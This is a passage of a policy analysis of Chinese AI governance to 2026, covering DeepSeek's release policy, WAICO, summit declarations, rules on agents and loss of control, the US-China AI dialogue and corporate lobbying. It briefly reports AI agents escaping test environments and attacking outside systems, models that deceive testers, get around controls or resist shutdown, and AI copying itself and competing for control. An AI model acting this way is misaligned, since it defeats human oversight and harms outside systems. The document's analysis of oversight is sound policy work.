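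The best explanation for Alibaba's decision is revenue. Keeping its flagship model closed sends customers to Alibaba's own cloud, and the company had already used this arrangement before anyone proposed the export rules. But revenue does not explain why a company would make its model worse at cyber tasks, which could drive away customers in the security industry.

The commercial effect on DeepSeek is less clear. Inc. Russia points out that closing the best models would make business customers more dependent on DeepSeek's servers, but that customers who need to keep data on their own machines could switch to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot. Liang has also shown limited interest in quick income, both in early 2025, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek founder in no rush to make money*, and in May 2026, when he told investors that the strongest models would stay open. The December policy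 gives him a respectable reason to depart from that promise, whether or not he wrote it for that purpose.

DeepSeek has not yet announced that it will keep any model closed under the policy. 刘 doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and a top-tier model would be the first real test. If DeepSeek sold hosted access to such a model, kept the weights and published the results that justified doing so, that would be good evidence that safety mattered to the decision. If it published no results and kept the weights closed even after a competitor had released an open model that was more capable in the relevant risk area, revenue would be the more likely reason, because under DeepSeek's own rules its model would by then have dropped to L1 in that area.

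## October 2023 to December 2026: what Beijing has accepted and what it has refused

DeepSeek's December policy is meant as a stopgap until the world agrees on rules, and the Chinese government has had several chances since 2023 to help set them. It has endorsed broad statements about AI risk, founded an international organisation in Shanghai and opened a dialogue with Washington. As far as their published terms show, none of these steps lets a foreign or international body examine a Chinese developer. At home, regulators have moved beyond chatbots and started planning for AI agents that people can no longer control.

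### Summits and declarations, 2023 to 2026

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum in Beijing for countries in China's Belt and Road investment programme. It calls on developers to keep AI under human control and to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace, but does not specify who should review them. It also opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. China supported discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI, but proposed no powers for it.

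Two weeks later, China signed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain, along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and that their developers had a particular responsibility to test them. The next day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to government testing of models before release. Britain chose the participants and did not include China, so this is weak evidence of what China would have accepted.

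The Seoul summit of May 2024 is better evidence. China did not sign the ministerial statement on shared thresholds for severe risk, although non-Western countries including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia did. The statement did not provide for inspections, and its main demand was that signatories help define which risks would be too severe.

China signed the Paris summit statement in February 2025, while the United States and Britain refused. The statement was mostly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable, and it contained little about catastrophic risk and no thresholds. Across the three summits, China endorsed the two general statements but not the one that would have led to specific limits. Three summits are too few to establish a rule, but later Chinese texts follow the same pattern.

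The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China presented in Shanghai in July 2025, supports risk testing, emergency procedures and sharing information about threats. It does not create a body to carry out tests (Xinhua, *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

A year later, the chair's statement from the next Shanghai conference went further on frontier models. It calls on the world's leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence", give their models guardrails and deploy them safely (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2026). The leading companies at the time were American, so the request placed little burden on Chinese developers. The statement also says governments should respect companies' "independent choices" on open source. It supports the UN's scientific panel on AI and annual dialogue on AI governance, neither of which inspects developers.

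Xi opened that conference with a call for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency procedures, as Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported. Governments can put all four in place at home without admitting anyone from abroad.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China first proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan and Malaysia, according to 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026). Indonesia and Kenya signed too, although both had also signed the Seoul ministerial statement. Five more states, including Vietnam and Iran, joined on 31 July, according to Fudan University's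 *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 12 August China's foreign minister counted 38 founding members, none of which belonged to the G7 or the European Union.

The agreement sets up WAICO, an organisation for cooperation. Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, analysed the text published by Russia's foreign ministry. In Kommersant's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), she writes that WAICO has only two permanent organs, a council and a secretariat. Each member has one vote in the council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. Members settle disputes through consultation, with no compulsory arbitration.

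Sytnik does not describe WAICO as having any power to inspect a developer, test a model or punish a member. Kazakhstan's official summary, as reported in zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* (2026), does not either, though it lists common approaches to governance, standards and safe development among WAICO's aims. WAICO would also have trouble using such a power because it has no permanent body of independent technical experts, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency has its own inspectors. If WAICO's council suspected a Chinese company of hiding a dangerous result, it would have nobody of its own to send, and China could refuse to let anyone in.

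The voting rule does commit Beijing to something, since the other members could in principle outvote it. But WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai, and the agreement has no fixed rotation of the chair among regions. Donations could also increase China's influence. WAICO can accept voluntary contributions from companies if the council approves, and Sytnik notes that the agreement does not cap what one donor may give or require a public register of donations. A Chinese developer could therefore help fund a body that harmonises technical standards for the developer's own products.

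WAICO may still influence how countries use AI. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that it does not need authority to do so. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places and regional centres for applying AI, and an official trained on Chinese models may later prefer Chinese standards. That would give WAICO influence over users of AI, but not oversight of developers.

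In November, China's Foreign Ministry announced that China had become the first country to ratify the agreement (La Verità, *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*). The standing committee of China's legislature approved it, according to a ministry briefing cited in Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The date the agreement takes effect is less clear. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November, but a Russian decree accepting the agreement took effect that day, so the date may apply only to the decree.

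### Rules at home for agents and loss of control

Beijing was more active at home. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, developers must get better at noticing when an agent misbehaves, stepping in, blocking it and undoing the damage. Users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say.

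These provisions are closer to official guidance, although CNA calls them rules. Global Times (2026) gives the document's title as Implementation Guidelines on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents. Chinese companies usually take guidance from three powerful agencies seriously, but neither outlet mentions a fine, a refused licence or any other penalty for developers that fall short.

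The AI Safety Governance Framework, also non-binding, has treated loss of control more seriously with each version. The first version, published in September 2024, did not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later, the second version added that an AI's intelligence might suddenly leap before it did these things, and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said this principle covered threats to human survival. Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, warned about models that resist shutdown.

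These documents are good evidence that some Chinese officials and their advisers worry about the same dangers as Western researchers. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told CNA that experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks and differ over how to present and rank them. But developers can ignore the framework without breaking the law.

The planned national standard for agent safety would change this. Regulators have begun drafting it as a mandatory standard, and China's standardisation law bans companies from selling products or services that don't meet mandatory standards. Tse said it would be the first of its kind in the world. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack outside systems. OpenAI's agents had done this to Hugging Face in July. Her remarks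 may indicate what the standard will cover, though the final text could be narrower.

| Instrument | Legal status | What brings a company under it |
|---|---|---|
| Filing rules for generative AI, 2023 | Binding | Offering the public a service that could sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Binding | Making or distributing AI-generated content |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | Non-binding | Nothing; it gives advice |
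| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Official guidance, with no reported penalty | Developing or offering an agent |
| National standard for agent safety | Binding once adopted | Still to be settled |

No binding rule in force depends on a model's capabilities. The agent guidelines apply to a type of product, so, as reported, they treat an agent that can break into a network the same as one that books restaurants. The Commerce Ministry's export draft is the only planned rule known to set thresholds for frontier models, and it restricts where models may be exported.

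The agent standard could close part of this gap if it required stricter tests for more capable agents. An agent's danger depends on both the model and the tools it can use, so a sensible standard might require a test of whether the agent can leave a closed environment before it gets access to live systems. A uniform requirement to keep logs and provide an off switch would be easier to enforce, but it would do less about the models Wang described, because those models get around such controls.

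### The reply to the American call to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of the most powerful models. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine models before the public hears of them. He also proposed coordinating the pace of progress within the industry and cooperating internationally. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the call.

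Beijing's reaction was hostile. At a press briefing on 14 September, Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. He called on all parties to develop AI openly and for everyone's benefit. In the remarks CNA quotes, he did not address embedded evaluators or say under what conditions China might slow down.

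State newspapers were more direct. China Daily called the three executives' statements a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and said "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". Global Times accused Anthropic of following a Cold War playbook that would use technical barriers and control over regulation to hold China back. Both editorials took the same line as the spokesman and appeared within a day of his briefing, though editorials in the state press are not government policy.

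That weekend, China's security minister, Chen Yixin, argued instead that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. He proposed strengthening China's own security in response. Even with that fear, Beijing might have had little reason to welcome outside evaluators inside Anthropic, because they would not work for China and Beijing had no assurance that it would learn what they found.

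CNA reports that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside its own AI companies. China relies instead on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Chinese officials could argue that embedded evaluators are unnecessary because regulators already get access to public chatbots before launch, but this holds only for the risks that the filing tests cover. An embedded evaluator could find that a model in training had learned to deceive its testers, which a provincial office checking a finished chatbot's answers to political questions would probably miss.

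Beijing does accept some delays. In 2023, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the cyberspace regulator finished its rules. That delay affected public launches in China, and Beijing controlled it. Amodei, by contrast, was asking developers to slow the technology itself, while China's government was pushing companies in every industry to adopt AI.

### Principle or protection

Beijing has at least been consistent in objecting to exclusive clubs. It made the same objection in October 2023, when DeepSeek was hardly known abroad and China had few frontier models to protect. It has signed texts alongside Western governments when they treated it as an equal participant, as at Bletchley and in Paris. It also has reason to suspect that safety cooperation is linked to efforts to contain China, because the United States restricts its access to advanced chips and Amodei has long supported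 those restrictions.

The best Chinese models still trailed the best American ones in mid-2026, so if every developer slowed down equally, the American lead would last longer. A Chinese official could sincerely fear losing control of AI and still reject a pause that kept China in second place.

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, in June 2026 and then became a founder of WAICO. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that it may exclude states that join both. WAICO's agreement contains no such ban. The warning was only a draft, but it strengthens China's complaint about exclusive arrangements, which dates from 2023.

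WAICO is the main evidence that exclusion is not the whole reason Beijing refuses inspection. China proposed the organization, hosts it and holds the treaty documents. If Beijing objected to outside evaluators only because Americans would choose them, it could have proposed a body whose members chose them jointly. It could, for instance, have offered to let experts from Brazil, Malaysia and South Africa test the strongest Chinese models before release. The agreement, as its readers describe it, contains no such provision.

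There were reasonable grounds for not giving WAICO an inspectorate. The companies with the most capable models are American, and the United States was never likely to join, so inspectors would have examined Chinese developers but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Few governments would volunteer for that. The threat of inspection might also have deterred the poorer countries that WAICO was meant to attract, which want training and cheap technology. But Beijing could have offered to accept inspections if the United States took part, and it would have risked little by doing so while Washington was refusing.

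The argument about clubs also fails to explain why there are no embedded evaluators in China. Beijing could place testers from a Chinese university or from Fangcun AI inside DeepSeek without giving foreigners access. It may have decided that state testing is enough, or it may not want to slow its companies down. Both explanations fit what it has done. It may also want to keep state secrets, but that motive is hard to separate from protecting companies because the same refusal does both.

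On balance, the principle explains why China rejects rules written in Washington much better than why it has not offered rules of its own with outside checks. The clearest test would be an American offer to let Chinese experts examine OpenAI's models in exchange for American experts examining DeepSeek's, but Washington has shown no sign of making one.

### The dialogue with the United States

The American and Chinese governments first agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials argued the talks would help Washington learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument was meant to persuade sceptics in Washington, but it would also give Beijing a reason to be careful about what it disclosed.

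A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman said on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their trade consultations, in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). He called the consultations as a whole candid and constructive but gave no details about AI. AI was now part of the same talks as tariffs, and the ministry was about to publish the draft export controls on Chinese models.

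Trump and Xi made the dialogue more formal in Washington a few days later. They agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents and to hold what the White House called a Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was to meet by November. Beijing welcomed the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

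On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to use their new AI dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports the same aims and adds that Bessent planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where the two presidents were about to meet. Neither account mentions AI companies taking part or either side verifying what the other shares.

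If CAICT and its American counterpart exchanged test methods and both used the same simulated network attack, each could understand the other's results. Any later agreement on verification would need such shared tests. But exchanging methods does not give either government access to the other country's models. The United States could explain exactly how it tests whether a model can help with biological weapons and still have no right to run that test on an unreleased model from DeepSeek.

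The incident channel has a similar limit, because each government decides what to report. Suppose an agent at a Chinese company escaped its test environment and reached an American hospital. Beijing could warn Washington within minutes, but only if the company had told Beijing and Beijing was willing to admit what had happened. Even so, the channel could keep Washington from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. The channel's details were still unsettled when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

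The Shenzhen meeting produced one further understanding, about military AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's official news agency, Xinhua, gave a vaguer account. The version quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Xi's call for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions.

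TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the unwritten understanding, and that they have yet to decide which operations it covers or how much human involvement is enough. For example, an officer who approves a list of targets in two seconds is formally involved in the decision. The understanding concerns armed forces, so it places no duty on DeepSeek or Alibaba when they release a model.

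President Trump spoke most strongly against international rules in Shenzhen, telling the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. Xi asked for more coordination, which was easier to do because he had not offered inspections and Washington was not asking for any. Neither president has had to say whether he would admit the other's inspectors. They are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

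## How company interests reach Beijing's decisions, and which way they push

Chinese ministries seldom say which company asked for a rule change, and companies seldom publish their requests. Outsiders have to infer corporate influence from the channels companies have to officials and from decisions in which companies had much at stake. They can follow two such decisions fairly closely: the softening of the generative AI rules in 2023 and the delay of a general AI law.

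### How companies reach officials

Public comment is the most open route. The Cyberspace Administration of China gave the public 30 days to comment on its draft generative AI rules in 2023, and the Commerce Ministry allowed about as long for its export draft in October 2026. Agencies rarely publish the comments they receive, so outsiders can compare a draft with the final text but usually can't tell who asked for a change.

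Standards committees give companies a say in the details of Chinese rules, which often state a general duty and leave a technical document to define it. For example, the 2023 measures require a security assessment, but the standards committee TC260 set the number of test questions and the pass mark. A company that helps write such a document can make a duty easier or harder to meet after the political decision has been made. China's market regulator also works with leading companies on international standards. It has led the development of 78 on AI, according to Global Times' *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*. CAICT can use alliances such as AIIA both to hear companies' complaints and to tell companies what the industry ministry expects.

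Closed meetings leave less evidence. Reuters learned of the Commerce Ministry's 2026 talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu only from unnamed sources. Other meetings are meant to be public. Premier Li Qiang met leading internet companies on 12 July 2023, according to the newsletter Pekingnology. In January 2025 he asked DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng to comment on the draft Government Work Report, the premier's yearly statement of priorities, according to Singer. Such an invitation shows that the government values a company, but it doesn't show that the company changed the text.

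Some executives also hold seats in political bodies. Lei Jun of Xiaomi is a deputy in the national legislature, and Zhou Hongyi of 360 belongs to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the main advisory body. Other members use their seats to ask for more regulation. In March 2025 Lü, a member of the advisory body, called for faster rulemaking on generative AI because of scams and harm to children, according to Global Times' *It’s imperative to ramp up generative AI legislation to support tech innovation*.

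Academics may influence Beijing's decisions more than executives do. Singer and colleagues describe academics as main channels for policy ideas in China. One such academic, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. A company can therefore benefit from a scholar's argument without making it itself.

Company interests can influence decisions even when no company lobbies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the planning commission has promoted reviews of how new regulations would affect the economy, particularly business confidence. A ministry that proposes a costly rule then has to consider the investment the rule might deter.

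### The softening of the 2023 measures

The generative AI measures are the best test of these channels because the draft and final versions are both public and came out only three months apart. Sun and Zeng compared the two in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, and the law firm Cooley (2023) also noted that the final version dropped the identity check.

| Subject | April draft | July text | Burden on companies |
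|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | No exemption for research or internal use | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Lighter |
| Training data | Ensure that data are authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve quality | Lighter |
| Illegal answers | Prevent the model from repeating them within three months | Stop, remove and report them | Lighter |
| Security assessment | All public services | Services that could sway opinion or mobilise people | Lighter |
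| User profiling | Banned if based on users' inputs | Ban dropped | Lighter |
| Users' identity | Providers must verify it | Requirement dropped | Lighter |
| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; suspension or termination | Suspension, plus any penalties under other laws | Lighter |
| State inspection | Describe training data and algorithms | Explain them and give technical and data support | Partly heavier |
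| Contracts | None required | Service agreement with registered users | Heavier |

Companies had reason to welcome all the lighter duties, but that doesn't prove they asked for them. The best evidence that they did concerns training data. A developer that collects text from the internet cannot guarantee that all of it is true, and the Carnegie Endowment calls the April draft's standard effectively impossible to meet. It reports that Chinese scholars suggested softer wording for the strictest provisions at roundtables and in articles, and that Baidu "quietly lobbied" for similar changes. Baidu had opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users a month before the draft appeared, so the rule threatened a product it was about to launch.

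According to Sun and Zeng, comments from Xiaomi, SenseTime, Yitu, Megvii and CloudWalk, and from research institutes tied to bodies such as the industry ministry, also seem to have influenced the text. They do not link any company to a specific clause. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, say only that the authorities revised the draft substantially after public feedback.

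Companies also had a motive to seek changes to several other clauses, but they are not known to have asked for them. Dropping the ban on profiling, for example, helped companies that depend on advertising, such as Baidu and Tencent. The narrower scope resolved a question that lawyers were raising at the time, including Sun and Zeng, who asked in print whether a service licensed to one company for internal use would count as a public one. However, their article came out on 23 June 2023, a month after the Cyberspace Administration had approved the final version internally.

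That approval, on 23 May, came only 13 days after the comment period closed. Officials had little time to rework the text from written comments alone, so they had probably heard the main objections already. Li Qiang's meeting with internet companies on 12 July, the day before the measures came out, was almost certainly too late to change them. Beijing seems instead to have used the meeting and the release together to signal that the crackdown on technology companies was over.

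Officials had their own reasons to relax the rules. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind. The planning commission, which is responsible for growth, was listed second among the agencies that issued the final measures, after the Cyberspace Administration. The final text also added three articles encouraging innovation. Baidu was asking for changes that a powerful part of the government probably wanted anyway. Companies and scholars may have had more influence on which clauses changed than on the decision to relax the rules.

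The companies did not get everything they wanted. Sun and Zeng read the inspection article as stricter in one respect, because it lets officials demand the training data and algorithms themselves, not just descriptions of them. In exchange, the July text required officials to protect the data they see. Public chatbots still needed approval before launch, and eleven companies had reportedly received it by 4 September.

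In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) argues that such rules do little to protect the Chinese public but help the industry by giving it information and coordinating it. The changes on profiling and accuracy support her argument, since both removed protections for users. The wait for approval is harder to reconcile with a rule that mainly serves industry.

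### The AI law that keeps being postponed

A general AI law could affect companies much more than the 2023 measures did. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for both 2023 and 2024. The draft was only a preparatory item, according to the legal scholar Zhang Linghan in the newsletter Geopolitechs (2025), and preparatory items have no firm deadline. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) nevertheless took the 2024 listing to mean that the draft would reach the legislature that year.

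In May 2025 the State Council dropped the draft law from its plan and promised instead to advance legislation for the "sound development" of AI. Zhang Linghan argued that the law was still as urgent as before, and that the new wording left room for separate laws on data, algorithms and particular uses alongside a general one. Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, observed in *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) that the law had not moved up the government's list of priorities.

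The AI law still had not advanced a year later. The legislature's 2026 work plan, as amended in April, lists 15 bills for further review and 19 for a first review, none of them an AI law. AI appears only among the preparatory projects, which the legislature will review as circumstances allow. In its May 2026 plan, the State Council promises faster "comprehensive legislation" on AI, but National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) shows no AI law among the 14 bills due for submission. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, the government has not published an official draft.

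Officials have nevertheless kept promising to speed up AI legislation. In March 2026 the justice minister promised faster research on it, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026), and in May a vice minister promised faster legislative work, according to Xinhua's *China to refine AI-related legal framework* (2026).

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the planning commission repeated the promise and offered companies some relief. According to iFeng, the rules will come with transition periods, guidance and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under supervision with more room for error. Wang also said developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Neither iFeng nor the South Korean broadcaster SBS reports whether they would have to tell the public or only a regulator.

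The law's supporters have mostly been scholars and legislators. Quan Heng, the party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, and other deputies proposed a law in 2025 that would ban some uses of AI and regulate the rest according to risk. They argued that local rules such as Shanghai's carry too little legal weight for technology used across the country. That December, Shi Jianzhong, a senior government adviser, used an article in the Communist Party's legal newspaper to call for progress on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025).

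Security officials have also pushed for rules of some kind. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks to be set up soon, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

Others have argued for waiting. MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025) reports that Zhou Guangquan, a senior member of the legislature's constitution and law committee, saw no immediate urgency in 2025 and was reluctant to adopt the European Union's risk-based approach. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, said in People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* that trying to write perfect rules early was unrealistic and could stifle a technology. Zhang Linghan, in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), presents quick rules for particular problems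 as China's distinctive approach.

No major Chinese developer is known to have opposed the law publicly. MLex's *China treads carefully on AI legislation amid US rivalry* links China's caution to industry's demands for flexibility as well as to competition with the United States. But the delay would also make sense without lobbying. According to a DigiChina *Forum* on China's five-year plan, the state often puts off sweeping laws until problems become highly visible and politically important.

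Company interests are easier to see in the drafts scholars have circulated. According to Akin Gump, the 2024 version of one model law would require a licence only for AI activities on a "negative list" and registration for others, to avoid excessive compliance work. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a rival draft by Zhang, Yang and other scholars, would let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases. It is uncertain how much either draft will influence an official law, but if the people who want a law are already protecting the industry, companies have less need to fight it.

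The delay has also helped companies in the United States. Geopolitechs notes that some have cited China's lack of a comprehensive AI law as a reason not to regulate too strictly at home.

### What pushes companies away from external oversight

Speed is the most obvious commercial reason to avoid an outside examiner, because a developer that waits for a test result may lose customers to one that doesn't. For example, a foreign test required before release would have disrupted Moonshot's schedule for Kimi K3. A public chatbot would need such a test in addition to Chinese approval.

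Trade secrets are a stronger reason to resist inspection inside a company. Even an inspector who never copied the weights could leak details of the training data or an unpublished method, which could save a competitor months of work. Companies may find Chinese inspectors easier to accept than foreign ones, because Beijing can punish an official who leaks.

The state also guards some company secrets. The Carnegie Endowment cites reports that some DeepSeek employees surrendered their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets, and that provincial authorities screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders. A company under such restrictions could hardly open its training records to a foreign institute, even if its managers wanted to.

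An inspector in a data centre might also learn which processors a Chinese developer uses and where it gets them, and Washington could use that information to tighten export controls. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a shortage of advanced chips may have delayed DeepSeek's R2 model, so the company had reason to protect its remaining supply. This concern would apply even to a company that had obtained all its chips legally, though no Chinese developer is known to have given it as a reason for refusing inspection.

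Companies also have reason to fear rules written in Washington. Zhipu signed the safety commitments in Seoul but was still put on the US Entity List, and when it listed in Hong Kong, it had to warn investors about the American restrictions. MiniMax warned in its listing document about a copyright suit by Disney and other American studios. Neither dispute is about catastrophic risk, but both give a company reason to worry about how an American authority might use information from a safety inspection. These warnings are weak evidence of what a company wants, though, because lawyers list almost anything that might later lead investors to sue.

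Any rule that made open-weight developers keep control of their weights could also reduce their large reach. According to iFeng, a study by MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese open models accounted for 17.1 percent of worldwide downloads over a year, compared with 15.8 percent for American ones. Users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 600 million times and built over 170,000 other models from them. Download counts don't show how many people use the models or how much income they bring in.

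### What pushes companies toward it

Foreign sales are the strongest reason for a company to accept outside checks. According to its listing document, MiniMax earned more than 70 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 outside mainland China. It would therefore lose more from exclusion by a foreign regulator than a company that sells mainly at home. The EU AI Act can already require it to provide information as a condition of staying in the European market. By December 2025, despite the risk of exclusion, MiniMax had still not published the safety framework it promised under the Seoul commitments.

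Business customers may also want assurance from someone other than the seller. Fangcun AI's Li Xiaojian told the Global Times that independent assessments help companies understand risks before they deploy an AI system. Li's company does such assessments, so he benefits from demand for them. But Fangcun's tests did help DeepSeek. They found that its new model approached or matched leading closed models in several areas of safety, which is more persuasive coming from an outsider than from DeepSeek's own advertising.

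A common standard would save exporters from testing the same model differently for each country. China's market regulator says the country has worked with several others on a guide to generative AI risks such as deepfakes and model poisoning, according to Global Times. The guide could give companies consistent requirements, but someone outside each company would still have to check that it meets them. Chinese companies could support a shared test while insisting that only a Chinese laboratory run it.

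Developers could also want protection from less careful competitors. Suppose Moonshot wants to spend two months testing whether a model could aid cyberattacks, but expects DeepSeek to release a similar model without testing. A rule requiring both to wait would let Moonshot be careful without losing customers to DeepSeek. Concern about less careful competitors has already led some American companies to weaken their promises to pause. A rule that applied only in China would not protect either company from OpenAI or Anthropic, so developers seeking this protection would have more reason to support an international rule. However, no major Chinese developer is known to have asked for inspections on these grounds.

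Companies have more immediate reasons to resist oversight than to support it. A delay or a leaked method hurts a company at once, while a foreign test helps only if a regulator or customer accepts the result. An agreement to recognise one test in several large markets would strengthen the case for oversight, because without it a company could pay for an inspection and still have to repeat the work elsewhere.

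### Which companies gain from which rules

None of the main developers has published a position on every possible rule, so their preferences have to be judged from how they earn money.

| Possible rule | Cloud seller with a closed flagship, such as Alibaba | Open-weight start-up, such as DeepSeek | Listed exporter, such as MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing the strongest weights | Would face fewer free competitors, but could publish less of its own work | Would lose a main way of reaching users | Would lose reach, but could still sell hosted access |
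| Foreign safety test before release | Could test a hosted version without handing over the weights | Would have to delay publication | Would gain if foreign customers or regulators accepted the result |
| Chinese licence for private transfers of weights | Could use its own data centres abroad, perhaps with automatic approval | Could publish the weights instead | Might have to delay deals with foreign cloud companies |
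| General AI law with fixed compliance duties | Could spread the cost across a large business | Would have fewer staff to do the work | Could give investors clearer rules, but at a higher cost |

Alibaba keeps its flagship model closed but still has a reason to support open release, since its smaller open models can bring customers to its cloud. A ban on publishing the strongest models' weights would hurt its investment in Moonshot but remove competition for its own flagship. Tencent has a similar conflict over DeepSeek.

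Zhipu has features of all three columns, because it publishes weights, sells hosted access and has shareholders in Hong Kong. But it could expect less benefit from accepting American oversight because it is on the Entity List. A British or European test might help it sell abroad, but an American one might bring more scrutiny without restoring its access to chips.

Because of these differences, AI companies can want contradictory things. If Beijing consults mainly the largest firms, it may hear little about the costs for start-ups. The Commerce Ministry's talks in 2026 did include Zhipu, but Reuters did not name DeepSeek or Moonshot among the participants.

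### Do companies lead, follow or react to Washington?

If companies influence the state, rules should become weaker after companies have a chance to object, and costly rules should arrive late. The 2023 revision fits this pattern well. The AI law also fits, since the State Council dropped it from its plan in May 2025, three months after Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs. But the timing doesn't show that the meeting caused the decision, and the legislature had already signalled caution.

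Other dates weaken this account. The government adopted the labelling rules in March 2025, a month after the same meeting. In July 2026 the rules on human-like services led ByteDance and Alibaba to shut down some features. The duty to register AI exports took effect on 16 October 2026, the day the Commerce Ministry announced it. If companies had controlled the timetable, they would probably have asked at least for a transition period. They seem to have had more influence over exemptions and details than over whether Beijing acted.

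If the state instead steers companies through pledges and licences, their promises should follow official signals, and several did. A Communist Party plenum called for AI safety supervision in July 2024, and AIIA's pledge followed in December. The government issued guidelines on agents in May 2026, and companies signed pacts on agents in July and November. DeepSeek published its release policy exactly one month after the planning commission told developers to disclose risks.

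The AIIA pledge is the strongest of these cases, because CAICT drafted the text and asked signatories to report on it. The timing of DeepSeek's policy is weaker evidence, since the company may have spent longer than a month writing twelve pages and setting up a committee. Its thresholds also went beyond anything Wang is reported to have asked for. Zhipu fits this account badly because it signed in Seoul two months before the plenum, and the Chinese government did not endorse the parallel ministerial statement.

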